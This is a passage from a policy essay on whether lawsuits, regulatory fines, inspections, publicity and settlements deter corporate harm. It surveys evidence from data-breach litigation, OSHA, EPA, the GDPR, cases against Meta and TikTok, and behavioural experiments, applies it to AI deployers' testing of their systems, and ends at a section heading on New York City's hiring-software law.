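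Lawsuits can raise security spending directly when a settlement requires it. Equifax had to commit at least $1 billion to data security over five years, more than twice the amount set aside for consumers, though it would have spent some of that money anyway after such a damaging breach. Evidence that lawsuits make other companies spend more is scarce. In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, David Hoffman and Alessandro Acquisti found that a company's odds of being sued were 3.5 times higher when the breach caused financial harm, and six times lower when the company offered victims free credit monitoring. Companies therefore have a reason to help victims after a breach, but the study did not measure whether the risk of being sued led them to prevent more breaches.

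California has tried to tie fixed sums to the quality of a company's security. Since 2020, its residents have been able to claim $100 to $750 each (since raised for inflation) if hackers steal certain data because a company lacked reasonable security. A breach affecting 100,000 customers could cost a company $10 million to $75 million, but a company with reasonable security would have a defence. A similar rule for AI could give a fixed sum to each person who received a harmful wrong answer from a system the deployer had not reasonably tested. Courts would still have to decide what counted as reasonable testing, but customers would not have to prove exactly how much they had lost.

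### Excessive liability or too few lawsuits

Business groups consider the Illinois penalties far too high. *BIPA’s Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses*, a paper from Littler, a law firm that represents employers, describes huge possible awards to people who have suffered no harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Identity Week that the Act had led companies to limit what they offered in Illinois or leave the state. The Act's supporters dismissed the outcry over the 2023 rulings as "fear mongering", according to Capitol News Illinois.

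Hartzog defends private lawsuits because public authorities have too few resources and too little political freedom to deter companies by themselves. Texas, for example, leaves enforcement of its biometric law to its attorney general, who won $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 but has brought far fewer cases than private claimants in Illinois. A company that operates biometric time clocks therefore has much less reason to fear a lawsuit in Texas than in Illinois.

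The usual formula sets damages at the harm divided by the probability of having to pay. If a missing consent form does $100 of harm to a worker and one employer in ten has to pay, the right sum is $1,000, which is what the Act now provides for negligence. Counting every scan as a separate violation would raise damages to $2.5 million per worker over five years, which would be right only if one employer in 25,000 had to pay. The harm and the probability are guesses, but no plausible values come close to justifying the larger figure.

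Lawsuits fell but did not stop after the amendment lowered damages. TMA News' *Illinois’ Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings* cites a law firm's count of 427 new BIPA cases in 2024 and 150 in 2025, the first full year after the amendment. The drop fits the prediction that lower damages attract fewer claims, though better compliance may explain part of it. The remaining cases show that $1,000 per person can still be enough to attract a lawsuit. At a typical 30% fee, a lawyer could earn $300,000 from a case with 1,000 workers but only $6,000 from one with 20, so small employers may escape unless a judge orders them to pay the winning side's legal costs, as the Act allows.

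## Regulatory fines and inspections

A regulator can act before anybody is hurt, and it can act against an employer with 20 workers even if no lawyer would earn much from the case. Its main limit is staff. In 2016, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts oversaw 8 million workplaces and carried out 75,000 inspections. At that rate, inspectors would reach the average workplace about once a century.

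The best measurements of the effects of inspections and fines come from workplace safety and pollution. Even there, it is hard to tell which part of a regulator's work produces the effects, because an inspector looks at the machinery, orders repairs and perhaps imposes a fine, and other companies may then hear about it.

### Inspections with and without fines

Inspectors usually go where accidents have already happened, so the workplaces they visit look more dangerous than the rest. To avoid this problem, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied workplaces in high-injury industries that California's regulator had chosen at random for inspection. They compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence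 interval 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspections did not measurably reduce employment, sales or business survival.

The Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence as moderate rather than high. The researchers did not have the list California had drawn the names from, so they had to pick the comparison workplaces themselves. Some of those may have been on the list but not been inspected, since inspectors had some discretion. But the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the bias is probably small.

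This result combines the effects of the visit, the repairs and any fine, but other studies have looked at fines separately. In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (2005), Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found that inspections with a penalty reduced serious injuries by 19% in the early 1980s, but by only about 1% in the 1990s. Amelia Haviland and colleagues later found that injuries at Pennsylvania factories with 20 to 250 employees fell by 19–24% a year in the two years after an inspection with a penalty, but did not detectably fall after one without. The fines may not explain the difference, because inspectors impose them where they find something serious to repair.

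Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, combined 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. Results varied widely between studies, and the two most recent alone showed an 11% lower risk. The researchers also report that high penalties made enforcement more effective, while low penalties did not. However, in one American study, inspections and advisory visits were associated with fewer deaths at work, but higher average penalties were not.

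Some companies improve only where they have been inspected. Schubert and colleagues describe one study in which an inspection at one site did not make the company's other sites safer, and another in which companies caught in one state committed fewer violations there but more elsewhere. A deployer that runs a single chatbot for the whole country would find it harder to confine improvements to one place, because a correction reaches all its customers at once. But a chatbot's faults are harder for an inspector to spot than a missing guardrail at a worksite, because they appear only when someone asks the right questions.

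### What publicity adds

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a threshold, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) used this threshold to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine. Where the threshold was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first would appear in a press release. Employers could not aim for a penalty just below the threshold because OSHA did not disclose it.

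A press release about one workplace led to 73% fewer violations at others in the same sector within five kilometres. Earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28–48%, so publicity about a nearby workplace apparently had a larger effect than an inspection. Serious accidents also became less common. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. Johnson's 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so that figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The study measures only what publicity adds to a substantial fine, so it doesn't show what publicity would do without one.

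Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, probably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions. Business customers can also apply pressure. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients worried more about the press releases than about the fines.

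Economists measure a company's reputational loss by taking the fall in its market value when the news breaks and subtracting the fine and any compensation. If a company loses £100 million in value over a £10 million penalty, investors expect it to lose £90 million in other ways, mostly through lost business. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo applied this method to British financial firms in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). The reputational loss averaged nearly nine times the financial penalty, but it appeared only when the firm had wronged its customers or investors, not when the victims were third parties.

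Pollution fits the same pattern. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluters' market value fell by about the amount of their legal penalties, so damage to their reputations cost them almost nothing more. Most victims of pollution are neighbours, not customers. Similarly, an airline whose chatbot misleads passengers risks losing their business, but for an employer whose software wrongly rejects job applicants, the fine is the main threat.

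### Pollution fines that rise for repeat offenders

A fine can also influence companies that did not pay it. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that after a fine against one American paper mill, violations of water pollution rules in the same state fell by about two-thirds the next year, mainly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Inspections without a fine had no detectable effect on the statewide rate. This contrast is some of the clearest evidence that fines improve compliance beyond what inspections achieve alone.

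Regulators can get more compliance from the same fines by saving the large ones for companies that do not correct their violations. Suppose a factory will pollute illegally for three years unless it makes a $100,000 repair. If the fine is $30,000 a year, the factory will pay the $90,000 rather than make the repair. If the fine is $10,000 in the first year and $60,000 in each of the next two, it will make the repair after the first fine at the latest. The regulator collects no more than $10,000, and the pollution stops sooner.

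The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can label a plant with severe or repeated air pollution violations a "high priority violator" and then subject it to closer scrutiny and higher fines. According to *A Sparse Grid Approach for the Nonparametric Estimation of High-Dimensional Random Coefficient* (2024), which reuses the pollution data, a plant loses this status only after resolving all its outstanding violations.

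Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this system achieves. Their data cover 107,705 plants, according to a summary by Figueiredo. They modelled when each plant would invest in pollution control, and used the plants' actual choices to estimate how burdensome they found investments, fines and the "high priority" label. They then simulated a regulator that treated first-time and repeat offenders alike. With the same total fines, pollution damage would be 164% higher. To keep the damage the same, the regulator would have to collect 519% more in fines.

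Those figures come from a simulation, because the EPA never switched the system off. They depend on plants planning ahead and knowing how the EPA treats repeat offenders. Many AI deployers would not yet know how their regulators treat repeat offenders, and a regulator can raise penalties for repeat violations only if it checks again. New York City's fines for untested hiring software also rise after the first violation, but they start very low.

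Regulators who rely on private auditors also have to make sure the auditors report honestly. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement on a randomly chosen group of plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution, even though the legal limits and penalties were the same for both groups. A deployer that hires its own AI auditor has the same arrangement as the Gujarati plants had before the experiment.

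Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of how governments deter corporate offences in *What Works?* (2016). New laws or punishments used alone had little consistent effect. Regular inspections combined with education worked better, and combinations of several measures had the strongest effect. The review covers many kinds of offence and uses studies of uneven quality, so it is a weak guide to how large any particular fine should be. Its findings are consistent with the workplace evidence that fines work best when an official also tells the company what to repair and checks that it has.

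### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, allows very large fines, but regulators rarely impose fines at all. The maximum for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the AI Act also ties its maximum fines to turnover. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, calculated from official statistics that only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. Many of those cases were minor complaints that did not deserve a fine, so a company with a serious violation faces a higher risk than 1.3%.

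Suppose a company with a turnover of €200 million has a 5% chance of facing a case, and 1.3% of cases lead to a fine. Even if the authority always imposed the €20 million maximum, the expected fine would be only €13,000. With a more ordinary fine of €500,000, it would be €325.

The largest companies face a different calculation, because authorities have concentrated on them. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in fines by January 2026, including €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies, had imposed more than €4 billion in fines by then but had collected only about €20 million. A company can postpone payment for years by going to court.

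*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that when the GDPR took effect, websites cut the number of outside technology companies they used for European visitors by about 15%. By the end of 2018, the number had returned to its earlier level. The first very large fine, €50 million against Google, came in January 2019. Websites may have prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when it did not come, although the study cannot prove this.

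Other changes lasted longer. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, compared European companies with similar American ones and found that the Europeans stored 26% less data two years after the GDPR took effect. Storing less data limits what hackers can steal. But both studies measure the effect of the whole law, including its paperwork and the legal advice that came with it, rather than the effect of fines alone. The reduction also doesn't mean that most companies obeyed the law, as privacy officers have said in surveys.

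### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for breaking an earlier promise about users' control of their data. The sum was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the company's shares rose when newspapers first reported the amount. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that Facebook could pay the penalty and keep the business model that had led to the violations.

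The settlement also came with a 20-year order. Facebook has to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before release and record the review. A committee of independent directors oversees its privacy work, and an outside assessor examines it every two years. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has to certify every quarter that the company is complying, and could face civil or criminal penalties for a false statement.

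The review before release is close to a requirement for pre-deployment testing, and it seems to have cost more than the penalty. Meta, as the company is now called, said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. The quality of the reviews is harder to judge. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, citing gaps that the outside assessor had found. In 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to let AI carry out up to 90% of its risk reviews. An order can require a review before every release, but someone still has to check that the reviews find problems.

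### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 over some of the same conduct. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used a personality quiz to obtain data from roughly 87 million profiles, and the state argued that Facebook had misled the public about who could see their information. State law allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. The jury counted more than 43 million violations by multiplying those statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them.

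The table applies the $5,000 maximum to four ways of counting. The population and user figures are for 2020.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| Each active Facebook user in New Mexico | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
| Each resident of New Mexico | 2.1 million | $10.5 billion |
| Each statement, for each person it may have reached | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

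New Mexico asked for a penalty of $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta argued that nobody had proved any harm and proposed $345 million to $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. On October 21, 2026, Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the violations justified the full $219.5 billion, then reduced the penalty to $25 billion. That is about $570 per violation, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, or about $12,000 per state resident.

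An attorney general can obtain such a sum more easily than a class of customers can. The state does not need a court to certify a class and is not bound by the arbitration clauses in customers' contracts, and in this case it did not have to show that any particular person had relied on the statements. The sum was more than 16 times what the class of authors who sued Anthropic obtained. The money goes to the state, which must spend penalties under this law on schools and other building projects.

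Lawyers quoted in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) say Meta has good grounds for an appeal. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, thinks the judgment's weakest point is that the state did not prove that particular people had seen the statements. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University doubts that the same company can deceive one person so many times. The count implies an average audience of 1.7 million per statement, more than the number of active Facebook users in the state. Meta can also argue that the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

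The appeal could take three or four years. If the penalty stands, interest of 15% a year adds about $10.3 million for each day of delay, so Meta has less to gain from waiting than companies that appeal against Irish fines.

A penalty this large gives companies a strong reason to check their public promises. The judge found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them. For example, it had told users that it would notify them when apps misused their data, but did so for only two apps out of thousands. If a bank advertised its chatbot as 99% accurate, a similar penalty could make it well worth paying to test that claim. But the bank could also avoid the penalty by deleting the claim without improving the chatbot.

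### Payments joined to safety measures

New Mexico brought a separate case against Meta over harm to children, under the same law and with the same maximum of $5,000 per violation. In March 2026 a jury set penalties of $375 million, equal to 75,000 violations at the maximum. The $25 billion penalty was larger only because the jury in that case counted nearly 600 times as many violations. The penalty per violation was lower, at about $570.

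The second part of the child-safety case was a trial without a jury, held in May, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community as a whole (New Mexico Courts, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid likened the company's platforms to factories, with harm to children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, show warnings and restrict its AI chatbots (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). The order covers only children in New Mexico and set no deadline for introducing the measures. Meta said it would appeal.

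TikTok accepted similar measures in a settlement with Alabama in September 2026, just before a trial over its effects on young people's mental health. It will pay at least $100 million, and up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach settlements of their own. Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, lists what TikTok must do for teenagers in the state:

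- let them choose a feed that does not depend on their personal data
- limit them to two hours a day and block use between midnight and 6 a.m.
- prompt them to take a break after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use
- remove filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
- make their accounts private by default and check ages more strictly

The settlement requires TikTok to change its product as well as pay, so the company cannot treat the payment as the price of continuing as before. But the settlement names particular precautions, and TikTok could adopt all of them even if they did little for teenagers' health, so the state has to know which precautions work. For an AI system that changes every few months, a required error rate would probably stay useful longer than a list of features.

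Measures that apply to only one company can also put it at a disadvantage, because a platform that restricts teenagers' use may lose them to one that does not. Each company therefore has more reason to accept restrictions when its competitors face the same ones. Meta agreed to similar limits in a settlement with most other states in August and publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt them too.

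### When a fine becomes a business cost

Critics of the New Mexico judgment disagree about whether it is too large or too small. Meta said that such enforcement made it nearly impossible to do business in the state. In *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, Schuettler (2026) quotes Nidhi Hegde, director of the American Economic Liberties Project, calling $25 billion "a drop in the bucket". Meta's revenue in the previous year was more than $200 billion. State officials had argued that the company would change only if a penalty hurt its share price, but its shares rose 2% after the ruling.

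The share price is a poor test, though, because investors might have expected the $40 billion that the state had asked for, or might expect an appeal court to cut the award. Deterrence depends on whether the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains from the violation, and $25 billion may well exceed what Facebook gained from misleading one small state. Hegde's criticism fits capped fines better, such as the $35 million that General Motors paid for reporting its ignition switch defect late.

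Deployers can treat even a large fine as a business cost if it is rarely enforced. If a deployer saves $300,000 by skipping tests, a $35 million fine with a 0.5% chance of enforcement has an expected cost of only $175,000, so it skips them. A $1 million fine with a 50% chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $500,000, so it tests. Evidence from paper mills and Pennsylvania factories supports using smaller fines that are more likely to be enforced, since ordinary fines were associated with large improvements there. The review by Schubert and colleagues found that the fines cannot be trivial, and they must also come with a real chance of another inspection.

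Frequent checks may be cheaper for some AI systems than for factories. An inspector has to travel to a factory, but a regulator could question a retailer's public chatbot from the office, without warning the company. The main expense would be writing good questions. A regulator could ask hundreds of retailers' chatbots the same questions about refund rights, and change the questions often enough that nobody could prepare. It could then impose a small fine for a high error rate and raise it until the retailer fixed the chatbot. This would not work for hiring software or other systems that the public cannot reach, where the regulator would need a legal right to test the system or see the employer's data.

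## Experiments and surveys on how people and firms respond

Outside the laboratory, the effect of penalties is hard to isolate. Penalties usually come with inspections, publicity and repairs, and places with strong penalties differ in other ways from places without them, as critics of Viscusi's comparison of states pointed out. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) examined reviews of such evidence on medicine, road accidents, products and pollution, and found no conclusive proof that liability deters harm or that it doesn't. The one exception was the liability of company directors to shareholders.

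An experiment can change the penalty and hold everything else constant, but its participants are usually students, parents or members of the public, not companies.

### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract specified no consequence for lateness. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine 12 weeks later. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

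| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini think parents had been unsure how a centre would react if they were late too often, and whether it might refuse to keep the child, for example. The fine suggested that the worst consequence would cost about as much as half an hour of babysitting, and cancelling it did not make parents uncertain again. Alternatively, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

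The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested changes to the design, including that he be allowed to phone the managers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) then repeated the experiment in ten centres. Lateness rose again, most among families that had often been late before.

It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. When other researchers described the day-care situation in an online survey, respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. People can misjudge what they would do, so this does not refute the original study. But Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote's *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (2001) found that real drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Drivers already knew that the offence was illegal and carried a fine, so a higher fine did not make it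 seem more acceptable. The fine was also much larger. At the time of the day-care study, Israel's fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels, a hundred times what the late parents paid, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness.

A small fine for releasing an untested AI system could have the day-care effect on companies that now test because they don't know what would happen if they didn't. A manager who had worried about a lawsuit or a ban might skip testing after learning that the penalty was only a $1,500 fine. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by keeping stronger penalties available, such as an order to withdraw the system.

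### Liability in the laboratory

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, and compared how much safety they bought under different liability rules. An arithmetic test first eliminated two people from each session. The remaining students each had 40 units of money, worth about €6.70, and all made choices as a possible injurer, learning only afterwards whether they were the injurer or the victim. In each of five rounds, an accident had a 5% chance of wiping out another participant's money, and students could pay one unit to cut that chance to 1%. They then repeated the whole exercise.

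Students paid for safety 50% of the time with no liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. The difference between strict liability and negligence could be due to chance. Standard theory predicts 0% without liability and 100% with it. Many students were evidently willing to protect a stranger at their own expense, and liability seems to have mainly affected those who described themselves as more selfish.

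The students had little to gain from calculating carefully. When the victim stood to lose 30 units, the precaution cost one unit and reduced expected damages under strict liability by 1.2 units, so a student who took it gained about three cents. A company deciding whether to spend $300,000 on a testing programme has more reason to calculate correctly, and may also feel less sympathy for the victim.

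Raising the victim's loss to 50 units, more than the injurer owned, made no detectable difference under either liability rule. Theory predicts this result, so it doesn't contradict the evidence on judgment-proof companies. Under strict liability, the precaution was worth buying for anyone with more than 25 units to lose. The students always had at least 35, so the experiment did not include injurers as poor as the smallest Texas oil drillers. *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, by Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, reports another laboratory experiment, in which pairs of firms caused harm together and limited assets did lead to too little investment in safety.

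In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) ran experiments with more than 200 people and found that group liability sometimes encouraged them to cause harm, and to do it with as many others as possible. This makes sense if each additional wrongdoer reduces the others' share of the damages. A deployer whose system combines products from several vendors might also expect the vendors to pay most of the damages.

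*Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) also compared damages directly with fines. Each participant received 750 points, and half of them could spend up to 240 points on preventing an accident that would cost another participant 300. If the accident happened, the injurer paid 270 points in damages to the victim, a 270-point fine to a charity, or nothing, depending on the version of the experiment.

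| Penalty after an accident | Average spending on care | Best spending for someone who cares only about money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 points | 0 points |
| Fine of 270 points | 99 points | 45 points |
| Damages of 270 points | 125 points | 45 points |

The threat of damages led to about 25% more care than an identical fine. Baumann and colleagues suggest that a duty to compensate makes people feel more responsible for the victim. Participants also rated damages as much more appropriate, at 4.35 out of 5 compared with 2.33 for a fine. Some may have minded the fine less because the money went to a good cause, which would not be true of most fines.

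The ranking may also depend on the kind of conduct. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment by Desmet and others in which participants could lie to each other for money. Fines and compensation worked about equally well when people played once, but fines seemed to work better when they played repeatedly. A fine may influence people more when the conduct is plainly wrong, as lying is, than when they are deciding how much care to take.

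Moral pressure of this kind could affect an engineer or manager who decides whether a chatbot is ready. It probably has less influence on a finance department, because the firm loses the same $1 million whoever receives it. In practice, the probability of paying differs greatly between damages and fines, and that gap is likely to matter more than a 25% difference in a laboratory.

### The threat of a lawsuit

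Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they were to do various risky things, such as lending house guests a boat without life jackets. The students all read the same stories but were told one of four things about the law: that it imposed no liability, that it threatened a substantial criminal fine, that it allowed injured people to sue, or nothing. The threat of a criminal fine made students much less willing to take the risks, but the threat of a lawsuit had no significant effect.

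The survey's wording may explain part of this. John Goldberg, who had earlier defended product liability against Polinsky and Shavell, notes in a Jotwell review that students in the lawsuit group read that there were no "laws or rules against" the activity, only a chance of having to pay for injuries. They could reasonably have concluded that the law permitted it for a fee, as the parents in Haifa may have. Actual negligence law forbids carelessness and also requires careless people to pay for the injuries they cause. Goldberg therefore thinks the survey tested economists' idea of liability rather than actual liability law.

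The survey also didn't tell the students how likely they were to be sued or how much a suit would probably cost. A company's lawyers can estimate both, and may have earlier claims to work from. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that a vague threat of liability changes what individuals do, but it is little evidence of how a bank that has just paid a settlement will respond.

### How mock jurors treat a company's analysis

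The models in which testing creates evidence assume that a company's own records can increase what it pays. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving hypothetical cases to people eligible for jury service.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, was responding to verdicts such as the one against Chrysler over the death of six-year-old Sergio Jimenez, who was thrown from his family's minivan in 1994 when the rear door opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for new tools plus 50 cents a vehicle. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. After the trial, the family's lawyers told the court that Chrysler had cold-bloodedly calculated that fighting lawsuits would be cheaper than admitting the problem. An appeals court overturned the award in 2001.

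Viscusi thinks that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a child's life, when they should compare the cost of changing every vehicle with all the deaths the change would prevent. Chrysler might have lost on that comparison too. The better latch would have cost $2.1 million for four million minivans. At the $9.1 million a life that Viscusi recommends, a one in four chance of preventing a single death would have justified that cost.

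In Viscusi's experiment, almost 500 people each read about a car accident. The company had decided against spending more on safety in every version, but its reason varied. In some versions, it had compared the costs and benefits, using different values for a life. Viscusi reports that respondents awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done such an analysis, even if it had followed the methods that government agencies use. Awards also rose with the value the company had placed on a life, because respondents used that figure as a starting point. A company that took Viscusi's advice and valued a life at $9.1 million could therefore face higher damages than one that used a lower figure. In his later work on pricing lives, Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies' risk analyses.

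Related experiments suggest that jurors give little weight to economic arguments. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) reviews a book by Viscusi, Sunstein and three others that reports about twenty such experiments. In one, an airline had not repaired a defect because the repair would have cost more than the expected accidents. The airline was not negligent by the usual economic test, yet 84% of participants voted for punitive damages. In another, mock juries considered four cases based on real ones in which the courts had ultimately refused punitive damages, and 58% of the juries awarded them. Discussion among jurors made the awards larger and less predictable.

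ExxonMobil paid for part of this research, as Exxon had for Viscusi's comparison of states. Feigenson declines to judge the book by its funding and accepts most of its findings, but thinks it makes juries look worse than the data justify. The book measures verdicts mainly against efficient deterrence and ignores retribution, which is also a purpose of punitive damages. A juror who wants to punish a company for knowingly leaving people in danger has not necessarily made a mistake.

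In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, Robert MacCoun makes a similar point. He accepts for the sake of argument that analyses lead to larger awards, but questions the explanation. Viscusi attributes the larger awards to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once it has happened. But everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight bias cannot explain why the versions with an analysis produced larger awards. MacCoun suggests that many people may simply object to trading lives for money.

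The right remedy depends on the explanation. Viscusi would give judges more of these decisions, and his *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jurors did. MacCoun replies that judges have shown hindsight bias in at least two other studies. If the objection is moral, though, removing the jury would overrule the public's values rather than correct an error.

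### What this means for test records

These experiments don't show that a deployer would fare better in court if it never tested. Even the companies without a formal analysis had decided against spending more on safety, so Viscusi did not compare a company that knew of a danger with one that had never looked for it. He also did not study a company that found a fault and repaired it. The document that creates legal risk is one that records a serious fault and then explains that fixing it would cost too much.

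Even if test records increase awards, testing can still save a company money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untested medical chatbot has a 2% chance of causing an injury that leads to a $10 million award. The expected cost is $200,000. Testing and repairs cut the chance to 0.5%, but the records double the award to $20 million, so the expected cost falls to $100,000. It would have fallen to $50,000 if jurors had ignored the records. The records would have to quadruple the award to eliminate the saving. The danger is greater for a company that tests but repairs nothing, because the records can increase the award while the chance of an injury stays at 2%.

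Viscusi (2002) found that awards also varied with how the economic analysis was presented at trial. In four experiments, Jaeger (2021) found that ordinary people consistently judged whether behaviour was reasonable by what other people did, and never by whether a precaution was worth its cost. Showing that it tested harder than its competitors might therefore help a deployer more than proving that further tests weren't worth the money. Judging by common practice would also protect careless companies in an industry where few test properly.

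### What companies say

Interviews and surveys reach the people who make decisions about safety, but the answers depend on who is asked. George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed staff at large American manufacturers for *Designing Safer Products* (1983), a study for the research organisation RAND. They concluded that product liability influenced design more than regulation or market pressure did, but that designers learned from it only to be careful or face a lawsuit, not how careful to be or what to change. Many of the interviewees worked in product safety and may have had reason to stress the legal threat that justified their departments.

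The Conference Board, a business research group, got different answers about product liability from risk managers and chief executives. In its 1987 report, corporate risk managers described the effects as modest. In a 1988 report, many chief executives said that liability had led them to drop products or cancel new ones, though some had also made products safer. The executives may have known more about cancelled products, or may have wanted to support the campaign for tort reform.

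For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders in the field. The officers said detailed rules mattered less to them than the Federal Trade Commission's broad and somewhat unpredictable power to act against unfair or deceptive conduct. Because they could not be sure what the agency would object to next, they tried to anticipate what customers would expect. Laws requiring companies to announce data breaches also helped them get their managers' attention. The officers' response to uncertainty fits Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation of the day-care result, that people are more careful when they don't know the worst that can happen. But leading privacy officers at large companies are probably the most likely to respond to uncertainty by doing more. A small deployer without a legal department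 might not notice the threat of enforcement.

The privacy group noyb surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals for a January 2024 report. About three-quarters thought an authority inspecting an average company would find significant violations. Roughly two-thirds said that a fine against their own company would make its decision-makers take compliance more seriously, and about 60% said the same of fines against other companies. If they are right, publicising one fine can influence many companies, as OSHA's press releases did. However, noyb campaigns for stricter enforcement, and privacy staff may welcome fines because these help them in arguments with the marketing department.

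No published survey seems to have asked AI deployers why they test and then checked their answers against what they spent. General questions about motives would probably produce the same biases. Researchers could instead give product managers a realistic release decision, vary the penalty at random, and ask how many weeks of testing they would approve. The money would be imaginary, but the managers make such decisions in their jobs, and they would not have to say how much the law influenced them.

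## New York City's fines for untested hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has been able to fine employers that use hiring software without an independent test for bias. The law was the first of its kind in the world, and it is close to a direct trial of fining employers for not having a test. The results are hard to interpret because few employers have published a test, and outsiders cannot tell how many were required to.

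### What an employer has to do

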